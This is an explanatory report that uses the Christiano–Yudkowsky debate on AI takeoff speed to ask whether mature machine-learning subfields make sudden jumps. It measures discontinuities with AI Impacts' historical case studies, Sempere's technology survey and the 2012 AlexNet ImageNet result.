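# Gradual progress and sudden jumps in mature machine-learning subfields, and how to divide the field when judging them

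## The disagreement, and how the size of a jump is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by fitting to examples instead of following handwritten rules. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might have a thousand photographs to label, with a point for each correct label. The best published score at a given date is called the state of the art, and the list of those scores by year is the closest thing to a record of progress in most parts of machine learning.

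Suppose several hundred people have worked on one benchmark for years, and the best score has risen by about a point a year. Then somebody publishes a score fifteen points higher. Many people who forecast technology would find this very surprising, because in a field that busy somebody should already have found most of the easy gains. Others think there have been many such jumps in the history of invention.

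The fullest argument over the question was between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a series of long written conversations in the autumn of 2021. Christiano is a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) traces the disagreement to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky. Christiano took up Hanson's side in a 2018 essay.

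Both men cared about benchmarks because they cared about "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from modest effects to transforming the world. If takeoff is gradual, Alexander explains, people will see it coming, test the weaker systems and involve governments. If it is sudden, any safety work it requires must be finished beforehand. Twenty years of benchmark scores are available to study now, while no one can yet look back on a takeoff.

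### What Christiano claimed

In November 2021, after the two had argued about a program that learned Atari video games from roughly two hours of play, Christiano summarized his view in two claims. The first was that when many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, giant jumps surprise him, and he does not expect most of the total progress to come from them. The second was that many people will generally be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. He said both claims describe what is typical and have exceptions. He therefore offered them as his best guess about AI that transforms the economy, since it will be worth a great deal of money.

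The claim about jumps covers both how often they happen and how much of a field's progress they account for. A field can be smooth by the first measure but not by the second. Suppose a field gains one point a year for nine years and fifteen points in the tenth. Only one year in ten had a jump, but that year supplied 15 of the 24 points. Christiano expects busy fields to be smooth by both measures, so a test has to check both.

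"Typically" also allows for exceptions. On Christiano's account, the chance of a big jump depends on how fast earlier progress was, and on how many people worked on the earlier projects and the new one and how directly they were aiming at this particular measure. The chance shrinks as the earlier effort grows, but it never reaches zero. He told Yudkowsky that isolated events to which he would have given a 10% probability could not count for much against him. That is fair, because a forecaster who gives each of a hundred fields a 10% chance of a jump expects about ten jumps. One jump, however spectacular, doesn't count against that forecast, though thirty would.

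Yudkowsky accepted this scoring method. He pointed out that even a jerky process looks uneventful nearly all the time. In a jerky world, Christiano would therefore gain a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back a larger amount every year or two, so neither can settle the disagreement by picking a favourable example.

Christiano also gave a rough ordering of subfields (parts of machine learning that one can treat as a unit when judging progress) from the least crowded to the most:

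1. learning Atari games from very little play
2. language modelling in 2016
3. computer vision in 2014
4. language modelling in 2021
5. computer vision in 2021

Language modelling is the task of predicting the next piece of a text, and computer vision is the task of interpreting images. The entries are dated because crowding changes over time. By 2021, language modelling was more crowded than vision research had been in 2014. He thought anything close to transformative AI would be far more crowded than any entry on the list. He estimated that language modelling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

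He gave this list in passing, without head counts or budgets to support it. It is still useful because it implies a testable prediction, that big jumps should become rarer further down the list.

How strongly a jump would count against Christiano's view also depended on how crowded the field was. He said that a large surprise in a field nearly as crowded as he expects transformative AI to be would falsify his view, and that a single example in a field a few orders of magnitude less crowded would seriously challenge it. So few people worked on Atari learning that a leap there would barely count. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name an event that would test the theory, he was told that present conditions were too unlike the ones it described. His complaint was fair, because a claim that applies only to fields larger than any that exist cannot be tested on current ones. Christiano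 responded by offering bets on work already under way, including language-model benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robotics and translation. That seems the right response, since plenty of people were working on all four.

### What makes a field mature

A field is mature, or crowded, when many people have spent years and a lot of money improving the same measure. The shared measure matters as much as the number of people, because a laboratory with a thousand staff doesn't make a benchmark more crowded if none of them is working on it.

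Yudkowsky also distrusted head counts because many people in a field may not be searching for new ideas. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on machine translation, and that most of them were applying existing techniques to one more language or adding a tweak that beat the record by a percent or so and earned a publication. A crowded field that works this way can still miss a large idea for years. His number was a guess and is weak evidence about translation research itself, but the distinction between working in a field and searching it for new ideas is useful. The count also depends on how the field is defined, since a busy field can include areas where nobody is working.

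### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky's position is harder to state, partly because he holds that the future is mostly unpredictable, with a few exceptions. He thinks the decisive step toward very powerful AI could come from a line of work that few people were pursuing, because investors fund whatever performs best at the time, and an approach with much greater potential may perform worse than its rivals until quite late. He asked Christiano whether the gradual view depended on the crucial line of research already being in the mainstream. Christiano agreed that it depended on something like that. He said the line need not be the most profitable way of doing anything, but he expected it to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

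The other part of the disagreement is about how much a measured gain matters. Yudkowsky sketched a story in which a company publishes a technique that looks like a 20% improvement. Somebody then adapts it to a different project, where it lets a system keep learning from its own experience, which had not worked at all before. The 20% gain on the benchmark doesn't reflect the new ability that the technique led to.

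His physical comparison was the nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes an average of 0.999 further splits, the reaction dies away. Raising that average by about a fifth of one percent, to 1.001, makes the reaction grow until something stops it.

Christiano's answer, as Alexander paraphrases it, is that if people can build an impressive thing this year, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive but still useful one the year before. People trying to make money will therefore tend to build weaker versions first. Yudkowsky replies that a weaker version may contain nearly all of the parts and have almost none of the effect. So a smooth benchmark curve is good evidence for Christiano's claims about benchmarks but much weaker evidence against this part of Yudkowsky's view. Because that view is compatible with smooth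 curves, they also provide little evidence for it.

### Jumps, kinks, and progress that is fast without either

A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance well above the value the earlier trend predicted for that date. This definition follows *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the range of human abilities. A kink is a lasting change in the rate of progress without a jump in the level. If a new method starts out no better than the old one and then improves twice as fast, the graph becomes steeper from that date without jumping.

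A jump makes a forecast badly wrong at once, while a kink makes it slightly wrong in the first year and a little more wrong each year after that.

Neither has much to do with whether progress is slow. A quantity that doubles every month grows quickly but follows a regular curve. Many readers of the 2021 debate miss this because Christiano's view was called "slow takeoff". In the wording that Alexander quotes, he meant that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four means growth of about 19% a year, which no living person has seen in the world economy. By Alexander's account, Christiano still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three.

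Alexander imagines a case in which the same history can look both sudden and steady. An AI system's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but outsiders can gauge it only vaguely. Someone gets a paper into a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes radically in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Later, someone identifies the right quantity to plot and finds that it had tripled every year.

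Yudkowsky treats such cases as a warning about hindsight, since someone who already knows what happened can usually find a measure on which progress was smooth. People can also choose a measure that makes progress look like a jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton. One could measure how much cotton it cleans per minute in perfect conditions or per worker per day in actual use, the cost of the result, or the number of injured workers. A new design might improve greatly on one of these measures and not at all on another. AI Impacts excluded measures that nobody was trying to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. The sensible precaution is to choose a measure that people were trying to improve, and to choose it before looking at its graph.

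### Size in years

To compare jumps in quite different quantities, AI Impacts expresses each one as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that it was worth:

**size in years = (new value − value the old trend predicts for that date) ÷ old yearly rate**

In the group's own example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. Today a new version reaches 800. The old trend predicted 610, so the excess is 190 units, which at 2 units a year is a jump of 95 years. Equivalently, the 200-unit gain is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves 95.

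Because the measure subtracts the elapsed time, if nothing happens for a century and then the whole century's expected progress arrives at once, the jump has a size of zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit technologies with long records. Many machine-learning benchmarks are only a few years old, and a ten-year jump on a five-year-old benchmark would equal twice all the progress made on it so far. In this field, a jump of three or four years already deserves attention.

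The formula doesn't work when the old rate is zero. When a factory makes the first scooter of a new model, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this formula. AI Impacts excludes such beginnings because every quantity that starts at zero has one. This makes sense for scooters, but most of Yudkowsky's examples are also things that could not be done at all and then could.

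AI Impacts answers that if a new ability mattered, it would also cause a jump in some broader quantity that people had been improving for years, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group concedes that it may not have looked at very broad measures carefully enough. Its answer is convincing for inventions that go on sale soon after they work, but less convincing for a prototype that nobody has sold or an ability that nobody thought to measure.

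### Why the choice of scale matters

When a jump is measured in years of progress, its size depends on what one takes the earlier trend to have been. For example, an invented benchmark scores programs that transcribe handwriting by how many pages they complete per minute on a standard computer. The best program scores 100 in year 0, 200 in year 2 and 400 in year 4. In year 5, a new program scores 1,600.

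On a linear scale, the field gained 300 pages in four years, or 75 a year, so the trend predicts 475 pages for year 5. The actual result exceeds that by 1,125 pages, which equals 15 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, so progress can be counted in doublings. The field had two doublings in four years, or half a doubling a year. The new program is two doublings above the last one, compared with the half doubling expected from the trend. The excess is one and a half doublings, which equals 3 years of progress at the earlier rate.

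So the same four numbers give a substantial jump or a modest one, depending on the scale. With a score that falls as programs improve, such as an error rate, the effect is reversed, and the logarithmic scale gives the larger jump. Suppose the error rate falls from 40% in year 0 to 20% in year 4 and then to 5% in year 5. A straight line through the first two points falls five percentage points a year and predicts 15% in year 5. The actual rate is ten points lower, which makes the jump 2 years. On a logarithmic scale, the error rate had been halving every four years, so the two halvings from 20% to 5% equal eight years of progress. They took one year, which makes the jump 7 years.

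| Invented case | Scale | Old yearly rate | Trend predicts for year 5 | Actual | Size in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pages per minute | linear | 75 pages | 475 | 1,600 | 15 |
| Pages per minute | logarithmic | half a doubling | about 566 | 1,600 | 3 |
| Error rate | linear | 5 points | 15% | 5% | 2 |
| Error rate | logarithmic | a quarter of a halving | about 17% | 5% | 7 |

Earlier data can sometimes show whether the linear or the logarithmic reading fits better. In the handwriting case, a straight line from year 0 to year 4 gives 250 in year 2, while steady doubling gives 200, exactly what the program scored. This favours the logarithmic reading if the scores are accurate. The other case has no middle point to check, but its straight line reaches zero errors in year 8 and cannot continue after that.

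Real records are often about this thin, and AI Impacts openly relies on judgement to interpret them. Its researchers assume a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly follow something else. They lean toward the exponential in doubtful cases and treat curves that do not bend upward as straight lines. They calculate the old rate as the average between the first and last points of the stretch they have chosen. When progress speeds up, they wait for two fast steps in a row before treating the new pace as the trend. They call a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, which excludes many jumps that look large only because the data are messy.

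Gaps in the data can make a kink in the trend look like a jump. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year, the rate doubles to 4 just after a measurement, and the next measurement comes ten years later. The quantity will have risen by 40 units when the trend predicted 20. By the formula, the extra 20 units are a jump of ten years, although the quantity never jumped. This error is much less likely for a benchmark with yearly results than for one that researchers revisit only occasionally. Secrecy can have the same effect. If a team improves its program steadily for three years and publishes once, its progress will look like a jump in the public record.

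### Equivalent gain

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree that a percentage improvement in a score is a poor measure of how far ahead a new method is. The more useful measure is the equivalent gain, which is how much more data or compute (computing work) the old method would have needed to match the new one.

The same gain on a benchmark can be equivalent to different increases in compute. Suppose a new method raises a score from 60 to 63. If the old method gained one point with every doubling of compute, it would need three doublings, or eight times the compute, to match the new one. If it gained three points per doubling, it would need only twice the compute.

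We can convert an equivalent gain into years of progress if we know how fast methods had been improving. If researchers had been halving the compute needed for a given score every year, an eightfold gain is three years of progress. If it arrives one year after the last advance, the size of the jump is three years minus one, or two years. For comparison, Christiano thought a twofold cut in training time was roughly what to expect when some people at Google think about network designs for a while.

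Equivalent gains are harder to obtain than scores. Someone has to run the old method with far more compute than its inventors used, which is expensive, or extrapolate its curve and hope the shape holds. Some methods also level off. If the old program would stay at 61 however long it trained, no multiple of its compute would let it match the new one. The equivalent gain is then undefined, just as size in years is undefined for a quantity that had never changed before.

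## The record of other technologies

Records of the tallest building, the longest bridge and the fastest Atlantic crossing go back much further than machine-learning benchmarks. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collects such records and gives the size of every jump its researchers found, measured in years of progress at the previous rate.

### How AI Impacts chose its trends

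AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. It then investigated the cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data, leaving around fifty suggestions unfinished or untouched. AI Impacts acknowledges that this skews the collection heavily toward large jumps. It wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, rather than to measure how common they are.

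A data point could count as a possible jump only if at least two others came before it. As before, a substantial jump equals at least ten years of progress, a large jump equals at least a hundred, and a robust jump is one that a researcher judges to be a clear break with the earlier trend.

The current page covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had a substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. The page counts 88 substantial jumps but only 63 events behind them, because one event can set records on several measures. (The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, under three definitions of the tallest structure.) Only 20 of the 88 jumps are robust. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

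| Event | Measure | Size in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | the same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
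| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per unit mass | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | warmest superconductor | 140 |

Earlier versions of the page give different totals, including one that listed 17 trends with a substantial jump and 13 with a large one. Several people had worked on the project since 2015 with varying methods. In 2019 they tried to make the methods consistent while still adding trends and correcting errors. In the project's summary post, *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) expects further small corrections but would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

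Christiano also made a claim about how much of a field's progress comes from jumps. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. So even in a collection chosen for its jumps, most progress came some other way. These percentages exclude smaller jumps and those the researchers judged not robust, so the share from all jumps would be higher.

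### Explosives, superconductors and particle accelerators

The largest well-documented jump is in explosives. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. Gunpowder, in about the year 800, scored around 0.5. The best chemical explosive of 1942 scored 1.85. Three years later Fat Man, one of the first atomic bombs, scored about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb.

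On a logarithmic scale, chemical explosives had doubled in power about once every 600 years. Going from 1.85 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings, so AI Impacts puts the jump at nearly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. On a linear scale, it comes to almost four million years. Neither figure means much as a length of time, but there is a large jump under any reasonable trend line.

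Chemists had worked on explosives for centuries, though AI Impacts gives no estimate of how many. Hardly anyone had worked on nuclear explosives, because physicists had only recently discovered fission. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible a few years before their use. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. Whether the jump happened in a mature field therefore depends on whether nuclear explosives count as a separate field from other explosives. The jump also came with an enormous increase in spending.

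AI Impacts doubts that the chain reaction, Yudkowsky's example of a small change with a huge effect, explains the size of this jump. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, so any practical way of using them in a bomb would have produced a leap on this measure.

Atomic bombs don't seem to have caused a sudden drop in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The evidence is weak, since the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign that atomic bombs were a cheaper source of explosive power in 1946.

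AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and can find many small ones. This is close to Christiano's argument, and the contrast between cost and power per kilogram fits it. However, power per kilogram also matters a great deal to an air force, because a bomber can carry only so much weight.

Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough, and researchers have long looked for ones that work at warmer temperatures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* begins in 1911 with mercury, which superconducts at about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record reached 16 kelvin in 1941 and 23 in the 1970s. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity much above 30. In 1986 a ceramic raised the record to 35, and the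 next year a related one, YBa2Cu3O7, raised it to 93.

The record temperature for superconductivity rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year from 1911 to 1986. It then jumped 58 kelvin in a year, equal to about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate, or 140 after subtracting the year that had passed. After that, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, roughly fourteen times the earlier rate.

The case study doesn't give the number of researchers here either, but the search had gone on for 75 years and had produced at least one Nobel Prize. Most of it concerned metals and alloys. Two physicists, Bednorz and Müller, discovered the 1986 ceramic after turning to oxides in 1983. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than the bomb is, because two people succeeded with materials outside those an established field had been searching. Yet their discovery was only a 26-year jump, and not a robust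 one. The large jump came a year later, after they had shown other researchers which materials to try.

Particle accelerators, by contrast, never made ten years' worth of progress in a single jump on any of the three measures tracked in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020). These are the energy of the particles, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle approaches the speed of light.

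According to HSF Training's *History of HEP and ML*, a course page on high-energy physics, dozens of scientists worked in Ernest Lawrence's team at Berkeley, which built a series of ever larger accelerators in the 1930s. From the late 1940s, physicists were building accelerators around the world. They were trying directly to increase energy, because a collision can only create particles whose mass its energy can supply. Accelerators therefore fit Christiano's account well from the late 1940s on. They fit it less well before then, because a few dozen people at one laboratory is a small group.

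### Where the jumps occurred

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they match what people wanted. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is desirable but not the main point. A "performance proxy", such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, comes close to the main point. AI Impacts also separated products from technical measures such as the temperature of a superconductor.

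| Kind of measure | Trends | Substantial jumps | Jumps per trend | Large jumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

This evidence that progress is smoother on the measures people pursue is weaker than it looks, because about half of the 88 jumps were in the heights of structures and the sizes of ships. The collection also has only three measures of overall value, meaning performance with costs taken into account. None of them had a jump, but Grace warns that they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed one.

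Some of the ten events came from people with unusual aims. As far as Grace can tell, the ship Great Eastern existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good to build. Its owners never filled its holds and eventually sold it for laying telegraph cable. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and it could not target anything smaller than a city. The gun was meant to frighten people, and its altitude record was a side effect.

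The Atlantic crossings are harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and the fastest held a title. Then, in 1919, two pilots crossed in a converted bomber at about four times a liner's speed. This jump happened even though many people had wanted to cross the ocean faster and had worked on it for decades.

Grace's explanation is that aircraft had been improving all along without appearing in the record. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft became faster every year, and when their range finally reached the required 1,600 miles or so, all of that progress entered the Atlantic record at once. Missiles also entered the record with a jump in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the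 way must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first to do so was bound to be far faster than any aircraft.

Someone could have predicted these jumps by following aircraft or rockets, but not by following only the Atlantic record. In these cases the narrower trend was smoother, although one would normally expect the ups and downs of narrow fields to average out in a broad one.

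Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Fast progress just before a famous advance was also common. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, which draws on his work for the same project, Rick Korzekwa reports that lesser-known advances shortly before a famous one often made the jump much smaller or eliminated it. He also found that the first version of a new device is nearly always terrible, which supports Christiano's point that people build weaker versions first. The clearest exception he knows is the atomic bomb, whose builders solved many practical problems before testing anything because they worked in secret and in a hurry, with very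 scarce material.

The project did not answer whether jumps are rarer when more effort goes more directly into improving a measure, which is the question that matters most for Christiano's claim. Grace lists it as still open. Answering it would require estimating the effort behind each trend and comparing trends that received a lot of effort with those that received little.

### What the count can tell us about machine learning

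Of the 38 trends, 12 (about 32%) had a large robust jump. The researchers picked trends that they thought had jumped, so 32% is not a good estimate of the chance that a machine-learning benchmark will have one. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

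The same selection can distort comparisons within the collection. Suppose ship sizes and medical treatments jump equally often, but outsiders notice a jump in ship size more easily. People will then suggest cases where ship size jumped and a more ordinary mix of treatments, so ship size will seem to jump more often than it does.

Some of the data are also very sparse. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 counts as a jump of 10 to 25 years, while two obscure gins of 1747 and 1788 each count as a jump of more than a thousand years. This is probably because little is known about cotton gins before 1747. The data for books have only one figure for every fifty or hundred years, so a value a century ahead of the trend is not very surprising.

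The choice of trend line can matter as much. Against an exponential curve, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time. AI Impacts used British warships as a stand-in for ships in general, but the size of those warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a fixed date (here, the late 1860s). Against that curve, the Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years ahead, and the warships had no substantial jumps. The hyperbola fits better, but it is an odd standard for what people should have expected, because it predicts infinitely large ships within a decade.

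Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied the same question independently, ran into this problem with the time taken to travel around the world. In his *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit is one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in days saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time. The trend in days saved would eventually predict negative travel times, which is a good reason to prefer halvings.

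In machine learning, a benchmark's maximum score can limit the size of a jump. Suppose a score has been rising by 5 points a year and has reached 60%. On a linear scale, the remaining 40 points equal only eight years of progress, so neither a substantial nor a large jump is possible. The historical count is therefore little guide to the jumps of three or four years that would be surprising in this field. AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess ratings and the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and found no jump of ten years in either.

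### Sempere's survey

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and no for 18. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the technologies).

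His standard was looser than AI Impacts'. For instance, he counted radar because it improved so quickly during the Second World War, although it went through several versions. In this report's terms, that may be a kink. He guessed that about a third of his 12 big cases would turn out to be large and robust if someone looked closely. That would be about 4 of 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

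AI Impacts' own investigations provide a small check on that guess. In a reply to the survey, a member of the team noted that the group had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had marked seven of those as plausibly big, and the group had found large robust jumps in three of those seven. If the same proportion held for all 12 of his big cases, about five would have such jumps, or 10% of the 50, which is close to his guess. But seven cases are very few, and AI Impacts had chosen them because they looked promising.

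These percentages cover the whole history of a technology. To get a yearly rate, Sempere took the technologies that had a big jump and averaged the time from first mention to first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, which matches AI Impacts' average for large robust jumps. When he left out printing and counted no year before 1750, the average fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year. The second figure is the better guide to a modern field, but it applies only to technologies that had a big jump. Multiplying it by his estimate that about one technology in ten has a large robust jump gives an overall chance of roughly 0.1% a year.

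For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump to 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been one, though other commenters disputed this. If there is such a jump, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at about 2%. He admitted that he had no principled method for raising the estimate.

The same member of the AI Impacts team suspected that breadth was affecting the results, because a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies and so has more chances to include a jump than one as narrow as condoms. Sempere then divided his list into broad and narrow technologies. Big jumps were equally common in both groups, at 24%. Medium jumps appeared in 29% of the broad technologies (about six of 21) and 10% of the narrow ones (three of 29), but these counts are small.

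## Image recognition and the ImageNet result of 2012

Of the two AI records in AI Impacts' collection, the ImageNet contest is closer to what Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won this annual photograph-labelling contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous winner. Within a few years nearly everyone in image recognition had switched to AlexNet's general approach, so the 2012 result is the obvious candidate for a jump in the subfield.

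### The contest and its scores

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, sorted into more than 20,000 categories by people recruited online. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. From 2010, teams trained their programs on these photographs and then ran the programs on a separate test set.

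The main score was top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one official label, and a program that answers "sofa" for a photograph of a dog on a sofa is not really wrong. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. Top-1 error counts only the first guess.

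| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 (ResNet) | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 (SENet) | 2.25% | 1.3 in two years | 37% in two years |

The scores up to 2014 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014). The last two come from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, which lists no winner for 2016. AlexNet's team also entered a version trained on additional photographs, which reached 15.3%, but the version trained without them is the fairer comparison with earlier winners.

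### How far ahead of the trend was AlexNet?

Only two contests came before AlexNet, so they have to supply the whole trend.

The winning raw error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and extending that trend in a straight line gives 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 7.0 points lower than that, a jump equal to 2.9 years of progress at the 2010–2011 rate.

For the logarithmic scale, the 2011 error was 0.915 times the 2010 error, and another year at that ratio predicts 23.6%. The number of years of progress in AlexNet's result is

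**ln(25.8 ÷ 16.4) ÷ ln(28.2 ÷ 25.8) = 0.453 ÷ 0.089 = 5.1**

One of those years had actually passed, which leaves a jump of 4.1 years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives nearly the same answers, 3 years and 4 years. It adds a third measure, the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of photographs a program labels per mistake. That number went from 3.5 to 3.9 and then to 6.1, a jump of 6 years. The researchers prefer the logarithm or the reciprocal to the raw error rate because they expect that reducing it from 50% to 49% is easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%.

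None of these reaches the group's ten-year threshold, but AlexNet could hardly have reached it. On raw error, a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead of the trend. On the logarithmic scale, a ten-year jump required an error below 9.7%, which no winner achieved until 2014. A lower threshold is more suitable for a young benchmark, where a jump of three or four years is already notable. AlexNet meets that threshold on the logarithmic scale and barely meets it on raw error.

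These sizes are very uncertain, though. If the 2011 winner had scored one percentage point worse, at 26.8%, the earlier rate of improvement would have been 1.4 points a year and AlexNet's jump on raw error would have been 6.4 years. If the winner had scored one point better, the jump would have been 1.5 years. One more team entering might have changed the 2011 result by that much. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous", and two earlier results can't show whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down.

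The organisers also changed some of the categories in 2011 and 2012, so the three scores don't come from quite the same task. This probably matters little for AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that a version of the program had a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 photographs, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner.

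The other 2012 entries are more informative than the trend line. According to AI Impacts, every other team got at least 25% of the photographs wrong, so none reached the error rate of about 23.4% that the trend predicted. The older methods had nearly stalled. We can be fairly confident that AlexNet was far ahead of its competitors, but much less confident about how many years ahead it was.

An equivalent gain would be a better measure of that lead, but three annual contest scores aren't enough to calculate one.

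### What was new and what was not

AlexNet is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker as it trains on examples. It has 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable connection strengths. Its first five layers are convolutional, which means they check every part of a picture for the same small patterns, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it in any other. Earlier ImageNet winners relied mainly on visual features that researchers designed by hand.

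Most of what went into the 2012 result already existed. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes in 1989. Other researchers had sped up neural networks with graphics processors, chips designed for video games that do many simple calculations at once. The ImageNet photographs had been public since 2009. Krizhevsky and colleagues combined these to train one of the largest convolutional networks up to that time. They also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off random units during training to stop the network from memorising its examples. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards, so the result did not require a huge budget.

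In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based partly on interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that deep learning (networks with many layers) took over because it was unusually good at exploiting large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. This fits the fact that AlexNet's ingredients were old. It also makes 2012 look a lot like the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, when a technology that had been improving elsewhere suddenly became good enough to enter a record.

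An attentive observer could have seen some of that improvement. In 2011 a group at the Swiss institute IDSIA won a contest for recognising German traffic signs with convolutional networks trained on graphics processors. The networks misclassified about half a percent of the signs, while human volunteers misclassified a little over one percent. The group also won a contest that year for sorting handwritten Chinese characters into 3,755 categories, more than ImageNet's 1,000.

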